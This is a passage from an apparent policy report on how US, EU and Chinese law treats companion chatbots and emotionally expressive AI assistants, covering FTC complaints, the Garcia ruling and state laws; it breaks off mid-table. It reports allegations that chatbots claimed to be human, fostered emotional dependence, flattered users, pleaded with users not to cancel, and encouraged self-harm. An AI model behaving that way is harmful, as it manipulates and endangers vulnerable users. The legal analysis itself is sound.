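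The complaint that comes closest to addressing emotional dependence has not led to a published FTC case. On 28 January 2025, three advocacy groups, the Tech Justice Law Project, the Young People's Alliance and Encode, asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the company behind Replika. The complaint is 67 pages long, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026). Its contents are allegations, and the FTC has no duty to act on them.

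The Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) describes two sets of allegations against Replika. The first is that its advertisements promised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misstated scientific research and used testimonials from people who did not exist. The second is that the app's human-like design deceives people into unhealthy attachments. The advertising allegations fit the deception test well, since investigators can check whether a study or a customer exists. The design allegation is harder to prove because a user can become attached without being misled. It might work better as an unfairness claim, with evidence that the attachment harmed people's health or finances.

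In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and more than 20 other organisations filed a complaint, *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation*, asking for an investigation of chatbot characters that posed as therapists on platforms including Character.AI. Falsely claiming to hold a licence is clearly deceptive and directly creates misplaced trust.

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions, with a particular focus on children and teenagers. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not Luka. The FTC asked, among other things, how the companies evaluate safety and make money from engagement, which is the kind of evidence the cancellation example would require.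 It issued the orders under a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

The FTC has since moved towards enforcement, though not specifically over emotional features. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS and ABC, notes that neither report described the conduct under investigation. In October, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency had formally demanded information from both companies.

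### Undisclosed goals as deception

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a broader theory of deception that could apply to an assistant's pleas. Its draft policy statement says that companies are likely to deceive consumers if they steer an AI system's outputs "away from the objectives set by or reasonably expected by users" (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy*, 2026). The agency developed the theory for another purpose, and its announcement (FTC, 2026) concentrates on hidden ideological goals and on state laws that might lead companies to change their models' answers.

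The same reasoning could cover hidden commercial goals. When someone's objective is to cancel a subscription, an assistant designed to keep subscribers steers them away from it. But Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the proposal distinguishes deliberate steering from errors caused by the technology's limits. A plea to stay that a model learned because users rewarded warmth falls between the two, since the company chose the training method but may not have chosen the plea. Evidence that the company noticed the behaviour and kept it would make it look more deliberate.

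Techdirt objects that what the FTC calls steering is editing protected by the First Amendment, and that the proposal identifies no deceived consumer. It cites Supreme Court decisions that protect video games and social media platforms' choices about what to show. The First Amendment objection is strongest when the government judges a chatbot's opinions and weaker when the speech is a plea attached to a $20 offer, because US courts give advertising less protection than other speech and misleading advertising none.

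### The ruling in *Garcia*

The most important US ruling on a companion chatbot so far came in a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. She sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before any evidence was heard. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of it (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, 2025). Conway had to treat Garcia's allegations as true at that stage, so she decided only whether they could support a legal claim, not whether they were accurate or whether the app caused Sewell's death.

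According to the complaint, Sewell mainly talked to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, one of which asked him to stay faithful to it. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character and that they both became depressed when apart. If that account is accurate, Sewell was emotionally dependent on the character in the strict sense.

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared chatbots with video games and social media without explaining what made a language model's words expressive, which they could still do later.

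The court also had to decide whether the app was a product, since product liability does not normally apply to ideas or words. Conway ruled that Garcia could sue over alleged defects in the app's design, such as the lack of age checks and tools for reporting problems, and the human mannerisms built into the characters, but not over ideas or expressions in the conversations.

That distinction would be hard to apply to an expressive voice. A sigh before a reply could be a design feature, because the company trained the model to produce lifelike speech, or part of what the model is expressing. The complaint described characters that typed similar mannerisms, such as stuttering to show nervousness or writing "Uhm". Conway treated those as design choices, so a trembling voice might count as one too, though she did not consider that question.

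Garcia's claim under Florida's consumer law also survived. She alleged that many characters insisted they were real people and that Sewell believed them. Conway noted that Garcia had not specifically alleged that Sewell believed the app's "therapists" were licensed. An adult who has read a notice that a companion is an AI would find it harder to make the same claim.

One claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, failed because Florida law generally requires physical contact for conduct to count as outrageous enough, and all of Sewell's interactions took place on a screen. The alleged conduct was also directed at him rather than his mother.

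Google remained a defendant at that stage. The court accepted that, if the allegations were true, Google could have knowingly helped distribute a defective product by supplying specialised computing services, which it contrasted with services that anyone can use. A company that rents out a voice model on standard terms would therefore be in a better position than one that knows about the risks and helps a customer adapt the model.

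Reactions to the ruling differed mainly over speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that Conway was wrong to leave the speech question open, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, predicted that the decision would encourage more lawsuits but warned that early wins like this might give plaintiffs false hope.

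### Settlements, bankruptcy and newer lawsuits

In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and others brought by families in several states. Mills counts five settled cases. The companies did not publish the terms. No court decided whether Character.AI's design was defective, and a settlement is neither an admission nor a ruling that other courts can follow.

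State governments have continued to pursue Character.ai. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that its chatbots encouraged users, some of them reportedly children, to starve or harm themselves (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour in October 2026, but the company had added safety measures by then, so the test cannot show what the chatbots wrote in 2025.

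Character Technologies then went bankrupt, according to Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (13 October 2026). Bankruptcy usually pauses private lawsuits and leaves people with claims competing for whatever money remains. In this case, it also made users' conversations an asset the company might sell. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says that 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale because the company holds private conversations about mental health and relationships. They also warned that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on minors. Their investigation had identified "potential" violations, which is not a finding that the company broke the law.

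In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had fostered his dependence and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility. Seven more lawsuits, filed in November, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too quickly despite knowing that it was too agreeable. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update may help the plaintiffs show that the risk was foreseeable, but each must still connect the model's behaviour to a particular injury.

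Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without outside safeguards, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the suit to give other plaintiffs a model and to show legislators which practices they might ban, whether or not Florida wins.

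Only one of the prominent cases is mainly about an emotionally responsive voice. In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who died by suicide, sued Google over its Gemini assistant. The complaint alleges that Gavalas used Gemini Live's expressive voice mode, told the assistant it seemed too real, and came to believe he was in a relationship with it. Google responded that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. If the case reaches trial, the sound of the conversations could be as important as their wording.

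| Matter | Legal status | Role of voice |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint about Replika | Allegations to the FTC | The app offers voice, but the complaint focuses on advertising and design |
| "Active Listening" | Settlement with the FTC | A false claim about listening, not a talking assistant |
| *Garcia* | Early ruling, then a settlement | The quoted conversations were typed |
| Raine family against OpenAI | Allegations in court | Mainly typed conversations |
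| Gavalas family against Google | Allegations in court | Central to the complaint |

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

In the EU, people who suffer psychological harm from an assistant will soon have a clearer route to compensation. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which avoids part of the argument in *Garcia*. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software. However, a major update could count as a substantial modification and bring an older assistant under the new rules.

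The directive imposes strict liability, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, any ability to keep learning after its release, and the needs of the group it is meant for, so a companion app marketed to lonely people would have to be safe for them.

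Damage includes "medically recognised" harm to psychological health. Under the directive's recitals, this means harm that a medical expert has certified, that affects a person's general state of health and that could require treatment. Depression diagnosed by a doctor could qualify, but guilt after an assistant's clingy goodbye or a high score on a questionnaire about emotional dependence would not. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so the user who bought the $20 plan could not use it to recover the money.

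Causation will often be the hardest part to prove, because none of the experiments on dependence can show whether an assistant caused one person's illness. Under the directive, if claimants present enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant records. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

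A similar dispute over words could arise in Europe. Under the recitals, information, such as the content of media files and e-books, is not a product. A company might argue that a harmful reply is only information. The claimant would answer that an assistant composes its replies as it runs, so a tendency to make users feel guilty is a fault in the software.

### Whether existing law is enough

Supporters of relying on existing law can point out that Section 5 already covers every kind of assistant, including companion apps, general assistants that people confide in and restaurants' telephone agents. A company therefore cannot avoid it by describing its product differently. TechFreedom (2026) agrees with the FTC that AI is not exempt from the law. Case-by-case enforcement also lets companies offer gentle voices and other helpful features, while penalising those that use them to cause harm.

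Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns of conflicting requirements that complicate compliance without protecting children. Ambrose does not oppose all new rules, and favours transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Legal pressure may also change products. Character.AI restricted minors' access to certain features after families sued, although it is impossible to know whether the company would have done so without the lawsuits.

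*Garcia* is the clearest argument against waiting for enforcement. The ruling came 15 months after Sewell died, and the case settled almost two years after his death without a decision on the design his mother blamed. The company was bankrupt nine months after the settlement. Compensation cannot undo a death, and a company with little money may be unable to pay it. In Europe, Italy fined Replika's maker more than two years after the first emergency order.

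Existing law is also better suited to payments prompted by an assistant's pleas than to emotional dependence. An authority can trace a payment to a particular plea, count the users affected and order refunds. Dependence may develop over hundreds of pleasant conversations, none of which is misleading or aggressive on its own, and the user may be the person least likely to complain. Product liability covers dependence only once it has become an illness. Mandatory testing for dependence before release could detect the problem earlier, and the planned Digital Fairness Act may tighten EU rules on manipulative design.

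Such duties would also make the older laws easier to enforce. If a company had to record what it rewarded in training and how its replies to cancellation requests affected users, a regulator could examine those records instead of reconstructing the facts years later. The company would not need to keep every conversation, and doing so would conflict with data protection law, which favors deleting recordings. It could instead keep its test results and a working copy of each model version, so that an investigator could play a sad voice to the model and find out how it replied.

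## US state laws on companion chatbots, 2025 to 2026

Lawsuits and investigations usually begin after someone has been harmed, so US states have started to impose duties on companies in advance. New York enacted a law on AI companions in May 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in October. By September 2026, twelve states had such laws. The laws differ on whether they apply only to products that offer a relationship, which matters a great deal for voice assistants.

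### New York's first law

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship. According to the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), such a system remembers past conversations to personalise new ones, asks unprompted emotional questions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition joins these three behaviours with "and", so a product with only two of them probably falls outside it. For example, the law could exclude an assistant that remembers a user's job interview and discusses it at length but only asks about the user's feelings after the user brings them up.

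The definition also mentions "emotional recognition algorithms", meaning AI that detects and interprets emotional signals in text, audio or video. This definition of the algorithms is broader than the EU's ban on emotion inference at work, which the European Commission does not apply to written text alone. But the phrase has little practical effect, because a system can be an AI companion without such algorithms, and the law doesn't restrict them or require companies to disclose them.

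The operator (the company that provides the companion) has two duties. It must tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though not more than once a day) and at least every three hours while it continues. A voice assistant can say this aloud. The operator must also make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. It is unclear whether a despairing tone counts as an expression when the words are harmless. A company that listened for tone would raise many false alarms, but giving someone a helpline number they don't need does little harm.

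The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation. The law does not give users a right to sue.

### SB 243 and the smart speaker

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. This definition depends on what the system can do, rather than on what its designers set out to simulate, as New York's does. A general-purpose assistant with memory and a sympathetic voice could therefore qualify in California even if its maker sells it for drafting emails.

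Before California's governor signed the state's chatbot bill, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that the bill might capture virtual assistants and the chatbots on company websites. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, also expected uncertainty about general-purpose products.

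SB 243 excludes bots that companies use only for customer service and certain other business purposes, and video game characters that can talk only about the game. It also excludes a stand-alone consumer device that "functions as a speaker and voice command interface", provided the device does not keep up a relationship from one conversation to the next or produce outputs "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user".

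A kitchen speaker that sets timers in an even voice meets these conditions. It would probably lose the exclusion if it remembered a user's interview and asked days later whether they had heard back, because that begins to look like a relationship. It could also lose the exclusion by answering a flat "great" with "you don't sound so sure", since that reply is likely to affect the user emotionally. A phone app does not qualify for the exclusion because it is not a stand-alone speaker.

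Read literally, the condition about emotional responses would also deny the exclusion to a speaker that told a good joke or read out news of a disaster, so a court might have to narrow the condition. SB 243 applies to a speaker outside the exclusion only if the speaker also meets the main definition. The law firm ZwillGen, however, takes the exclusions as a sign that the law covers any system that can serve a user's social or emotional needs.

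Operators must disclose that a companion chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Before letting it talk to users, they must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service, and operators must publish it. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, take reasonable measures against sexual content, and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

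A reminder after three hours may miss even heavy users. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, whose participants were all adults, the heaviest users averaged less than half an hour a day. A teenager who talked to a companion for 28 minutes every night might become dependent on it without ever receiving a reminder. New York's notice at the start of the conversation would reach that teenager, but there is little evidence that such notices prevent attachment.

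Unlike New York's law, SB 243 lets people sue. Anyone injured by a violation can seek the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, along with legal fees and a court order to stop the violation. But they must show that the company broke one of the duties above, and none of these concerns dependence or manipulation. For example, if an app answers an adult's goodbye with "I'll be so lonely", the reply does not violate SB 243 if the adult knows the app is software and the operator has a proper crisis protocol. The user would have to rely on general consumer law.

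Some children's safety campaigners were disappointed by SB 243. James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, called it "basically a Nothing Burger" and said pressure from technology companies had weakened it, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

### Twelve laws by September 2026

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), written by three lawyers and dated 1 September 2026, compares the state laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and those in nine other states take effect in 2027: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington.

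Most of these laws cover only chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, audio or video. A company can argue that its bot falls outside the narrower definitions because remembering a user's interview is a convenience and not a relationship. That argument is irrelevant under the broader definitions, which may cover a single spoken conversation.

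Research on manipulation gives some support to the broader wording. In the goodbye experiments, the most effective reply worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen, so an assistant can influence someone without a long relationship. But that wording also covers language tutors and recipe helpers. Every state except Hawaii limits this coverage with exceptions for business uses or narrow functions.

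The twelve laws have four kinds of duty in common, though not every state imposes all of them:

- **Disclosure.** All twelve require a clear notice that the user is communicating with AI. Some require it once, others repeatedly.
- **Protection of minors.** All except New York's first law and Rhode Island's add duties for young users. These typically include reasonable measures against sexual content, rewards for engagement, and emotional manipulation, as well as tools for parents.
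- **Crisis protocols.** All twelve require operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a plan for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis.
- **Professional claims.** Several laws stop companies from presenting a chatbot as a mental health professional. Colorado extends this to other professions, including doctors, dietitians and lawyers.

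The last of these deals most directly with misplaced trust. It would apply to an assistant that told the man with two medicines it was a pharmacist, but not to one that only sounded as calm as a pharmacist.

Washington goes further than other states on disclosure by requiring providers to prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human to any user. Several states prohibit such claims only with minors. The word "expressly" limits the law's effect on voice assistants, because a model that sighs, laughs or murmurs "mhmm" may sound like a person without claiming to be one.

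Connecticut's law forbids a company to offer a companion bot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, such as offering mental health services outside narrow exceptions. This is stricter than the law in most states, where a company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable measures. Safeguards help a company in Connecticut only if they make the harmful behaviour unforeseeable. That is difficult for a general-purpose voice model, because users can talk it into many roles that its makers never intended. The dispute over Advanced Voice Mode in Europe also centred on what the product was intended to do and what it was capable of doing.

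### Colorado's age estimates and draft rules

Most of the duties towards minors apply only when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, which can give companies a reason not to find out. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) instead requires operators to estimate users' ages using commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods. Georgia also requires age estimation, but only in proportion to the risk that users will reach sexually explicit features.

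In Colorado, an operator that knows a user is a minor must take "technically feasible measures" to prevent sexual content and "statements that simulate emotional dependence". The latter appears to mean statements implying that the chatbot needs the child, such as "I've waited all day for you". It is unclear whether a trembling voice counts as a statement if the words are neutral. Parents who campaigned for the law consider its wording too weak and want legislators to strengthen it in 2027, according to *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026).

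The duties begin on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general has been writing rules to explain them. Parts of the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would make a real difference to voice assistants:

- A "continuous" interaction can include pauses and extend across several conversations or chatbot characters. Someone who talks for twenty minutes at a time throughout an evening might therefore receive a reminder that a simple three-hour timer would never trigger.
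- Methods for measuring suicidal thoughts must have scientific support for their reliability, validity, sensitivity and specificity. The draft's examples are established clinical tools, such as the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale. Software that infers despair from a voice would struggle to meet this standard.
- Notices must take account of users' vulnerabilities and appear in a readable format on every device people use. The draft does not explain how a speaker without a screen could comply.

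The state published a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objects that this promise is not binding. At the same stage, EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

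### California's second law

Since the September count, California and New York have each added a second, much more detailed law. California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law) became law on 10 September 2026. It keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but imposes far more duties towards children. Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027.

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The risks include severe psychological or emotional harm. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from:

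- claiming to be conscious, human or capable of emotion
- discouraging a child from taking breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going
- expressing romantic interest in the child
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- praising the child out of proportion to the context

For children, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and its push notifications are off by default, though some memory is allowed from age 16. Use is limited by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. They are much stricter than a reminder every three hours, but they would not have affected even the heaviest users in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

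SB 1119 also restricts advertising based on mood, though it never uses that word. A company may not target advertisements at a child using personal information from their conversation. The factors it may use are the child's age, rough location, device and expressed interest in a product, which do not include sadness in the child's voice.

Companies with revenue of at least $500 million need an independent audit by 2029 and every two years afterwards. Smaller companies are exempt until 2032. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over actual harm, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

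SB 1119's timetable seems to leave a gap. The bill deletes SB 243's duties towards users known to be minors, including the three-hour reminder, and sets no later date for the deletion. Under California's usual rule, the deletion would take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the replacement duties begin.

### New York's ban on "unsafe" features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Many of the features it prohibits for users under 18 make an emotionally responsive assistant appealing.

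The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) applies to any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language, "including via writing or sound", and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. It does not require a relationship. It lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature, one of which lets the attorney general add more by regulation. Four concern content or conduct that few people would defend: promoting suicide, self-harm or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy or isolation; putting engagement ahead of the system's safety guardrails; and sexual material. The other seven concern the way a chatbot presents itself and treats the user:

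| Feature barred for minors | What a voice assistant might do |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is human, alive or experiences "human emotions" | Say "I missed you" |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority | Call itself the user's friend or therapist |
| Offering personal opinions or emotional appeals | Plead with the user to stay |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Call an ordinary essay brilliant |
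| Raising the user's emotions beyond a direct response to a prompt | Ask "Are you feeling low again?" during homework |
| Using personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | Ask about last week's quarrel |
| Deceiving minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature | Say that it gets tired |

The ban on simulated emotion covers "outputs suggesting" that the system experiences human emotions. That is broader than California's rule against claiming to be capable of emotion and Colorado's reference to "statements". A trembling or sighing voice could suggest emotion even if the words don't claim it. A company may therefore have to give minors a less expressive voice as well as a different script.

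The law does not prohibit detecting emotion, but it makes responding to it risky. Suppose a 16-year-old says in a flat voice that an interview went great, and the assistant replies, "You don't sound so sure." If the prompt is only the words, the assistant has raised the user's feelings uninvited, but if it includes the tone, the reply may be a direct response. The law does not define "prompt", and the definition could determine whether a speech-to-speech model may respond to a user's tone.

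Operators must treat a user as a minor until the operator has established otherwise. They may provide the barred features only to someone who is not a known minor and whose age they have checked by an approved method. Until the state issues detailed rules, the method must be reasonably hard to get around. An operator may accept a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. Operators must offer more than one method, including at least one that does not rely on government identification or that lets the user stay anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information used for the check immediately afterward unless another law requires them to keep it.

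S9051B also has narrower exceptions than New York's first law, which exempts systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Under the new law, a customer service or productivity tool for the public is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics. A general-purpose assistant therefore cannot escape by calling itself a productivity tool. The laws would probably apply to four familiar products as follows:

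| Product | New York's first law | SB 243 | Colorado | S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app that asks about feelings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General assistant with memory and an expressive voice | Unclear | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Speaker that only follows commands | No | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Restaurant's telephone agent | No | No | Probably not | No, if it cannot discuss other topics |

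Only the attorney general can enforce S9051B. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. A company whose chatbot gave one barred reply to each of 1,000 children could owe up to $25 million if a court counted each reply as a separate violation.

Steyer was much happier with this law than with SB 243. Levy reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that he called it "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". His group had supported the bill, and Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) states that the attorney general's office, which will enforce the law, helped write it.

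### Is the scope too broad?

Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says S9051B could force companies to restrict tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026). One reply is that children also confide in chatbots that aren't companion apps. If asking for practical help leads people to confide in a chatbot, as Shi and colleagues argued, a law limited to companion apps would miss many of those conversations.

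The objection to vague wording is harder to answer. Brinsa reports an example from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), in which a child confides in a chatbot and it replies that it is proud of them. The attorney general might see that reply as harmless support or as the flattery that the law forbids. The law applies to a feature that produces a barred output "at any point" in an interaction, so a single unexpected sentence might be a violation. SB 1119 requires only reasonable measures against similar behaviour, which gives a careful company a defence when its model makes an occasional mistake.

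The limit on memory could endanger a child. FPF gives the example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a chocolate bar containing peanuts the next. S9051B may prevent the chatbot from using the earlier mention to warn the child. California avoided this problem by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of memory. New York's legislature could add the same exception without weakening the rest of the law.

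Business groups also argued that New York was moving too quickly. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State asked legislators to let the first law work before passing another. That draft of the bill let individuals sue for punitive damages, but legislators later removed that provision. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the State Assembly, answered that legislators had to act to prevent more deaths, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Waiting would have produced better evidence only if somebody had measured the first law's effects, which the law does not require companies to report.

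Opponents of the twin bill to California's SB 1119 objected for opposite reasons. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce found the bill's duties too prescriptive, while the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego thought they did not go far enough.

### Age checks and privacy

Laws that protect children also affect adults, because companies have to find out which users are children. New York requires adults to pass an age check before they can use an assistant that has opinions and remembers personal matters. Some adults will not want to identify themselves to a company that also records their personal conversations. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, asked Colorado for practical methods of estimating age that protect privacy and free expression.

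New York's rules on deletion and alternatives to official identification reduce the risk but do not remove it, because a company can still make mistakes or break its promises. California lets companies rely on an age range supplied by the phone's operating system or app store, so they do not need to collect documents or face scans themselves. They can also avoid age checks by giving every user the protections designed for children.

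Estimating age from speech would be convenient for a voice assistant, but it would mean analysing everyone's voice for a personal characteristic. The assistant could also misjudge the age of adults who sound young, or misjudge who is speaking on a shared device.

### Free speech and the courts

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech, and companion chatbot laws do some of both. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether such a law is constitutional. Cases about other technologies suggest how the arguments might go.

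On 13 November 2026, NetChoice sued New York over a different law, which requires social media platforms to display mental health warnings. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes the law as forcing websites to speak for the state. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that a court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado.

A required notice that a chatbot is not human should be easier to defend in court than a warning about social media's effect on mental health, which is disputed. US courts are more lenient when the government makes a business disclose a plain, uncontroversial fact, and whether a user is talking to software is such a fact. SB 243's required statement that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors is closer to a warning, and so more open to challenge.

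Restrictions on what a chatbot may express raise a harder problem. S9051B would stop an assistant from telling a 15-year-old which of two poems it prefers, if it presented the preference as a personal opinion. If a chatbot's output is protected speech, a court would probably demand a very strong justification for such a restriction. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared, at an early stage of the case, to hold that the output was protected speech. New York can argue that it regulates product design, and its law refers to "design features". But the law defines most of those features by the outputs they generate, which weakens the argument.

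Recent rulings have been more favourable to age limits. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld age verification for pornographic websites, and in June 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over a law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, criticise the Ohio decision for relying on frightening anecdotes and ignoring evidence that social media's effects are more complicated. Neither ruling settles whether states can impose age limits on chatbots. A homework assistant that praises students is very different from pornography, which states have long been able to keep from children.

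AI companies have been willing to sue over state laws. Masnick and Gellis report in *Strict scrutiny stories* that in July 2026 xAI challenged a Minnesota law against tools that digitally undress people. Masnick and Gellis dislike the tools but consider the law far too broad, and critics of S9051B could make the same objection.

### Federal bills and attempts to override the states

Congress could replace the state laws with a national one. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors, require age verification and make chatbots regularly disclose that they are not human. A year later, Levy reported that Congress was doing little to regulate AI and that states were filling the gap.

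Some federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a provision intended to discourage states from doing so for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of those laws, but not the ones protecting children.

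An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so companies still have to comply unless Congress or a court intervenes. If Congress adopted the order's exception for child safety, S9051B and SB 1119 would have a good chance of surviving. Congress would be more likely to override duties that also protect adults, such as New York's three-hour notice and Washington's rule against claiming to be human.

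The Federal Trade Commission's draft policy on steering AI outputs might also be used to challenge companion chatbot laws, because in it the agency objects to state laws that might lead companies to change their models' answers. That argument would be hard to make against a notice that an assistant is not human, since the notice is true. It is also not obvious how an assistant that stopped claiming to miss a child would deceive them.

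## China's rules on AI services that offer sustained emotional interaction, 2025 to 2026

China has a single national regulation on emotional AI services, and much of it protects adults as well as children. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July. China had first regulated the data and algorithms behind AI, and then the content it produces. Legal Daily's *The extension of norms in AI governance* (2026) explains that regulators went further because a chatbot's messages can each be acceptable on their own but together amount to emotional manipulation.

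### From the draft to the final text

The Cyberspace Administration's draft (2025), published on 27 December, applied to any product that simulated human personality, thinking and communication and interacted with people emotionally. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, pointed out that this could describe nearly every public chatbot, because most will respond emotionally if a user prompts them to. The final text, which City-Yuwa Partners (2026) translated in full into Japanese, applies only if the emotional interaction is "sustained".

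| | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
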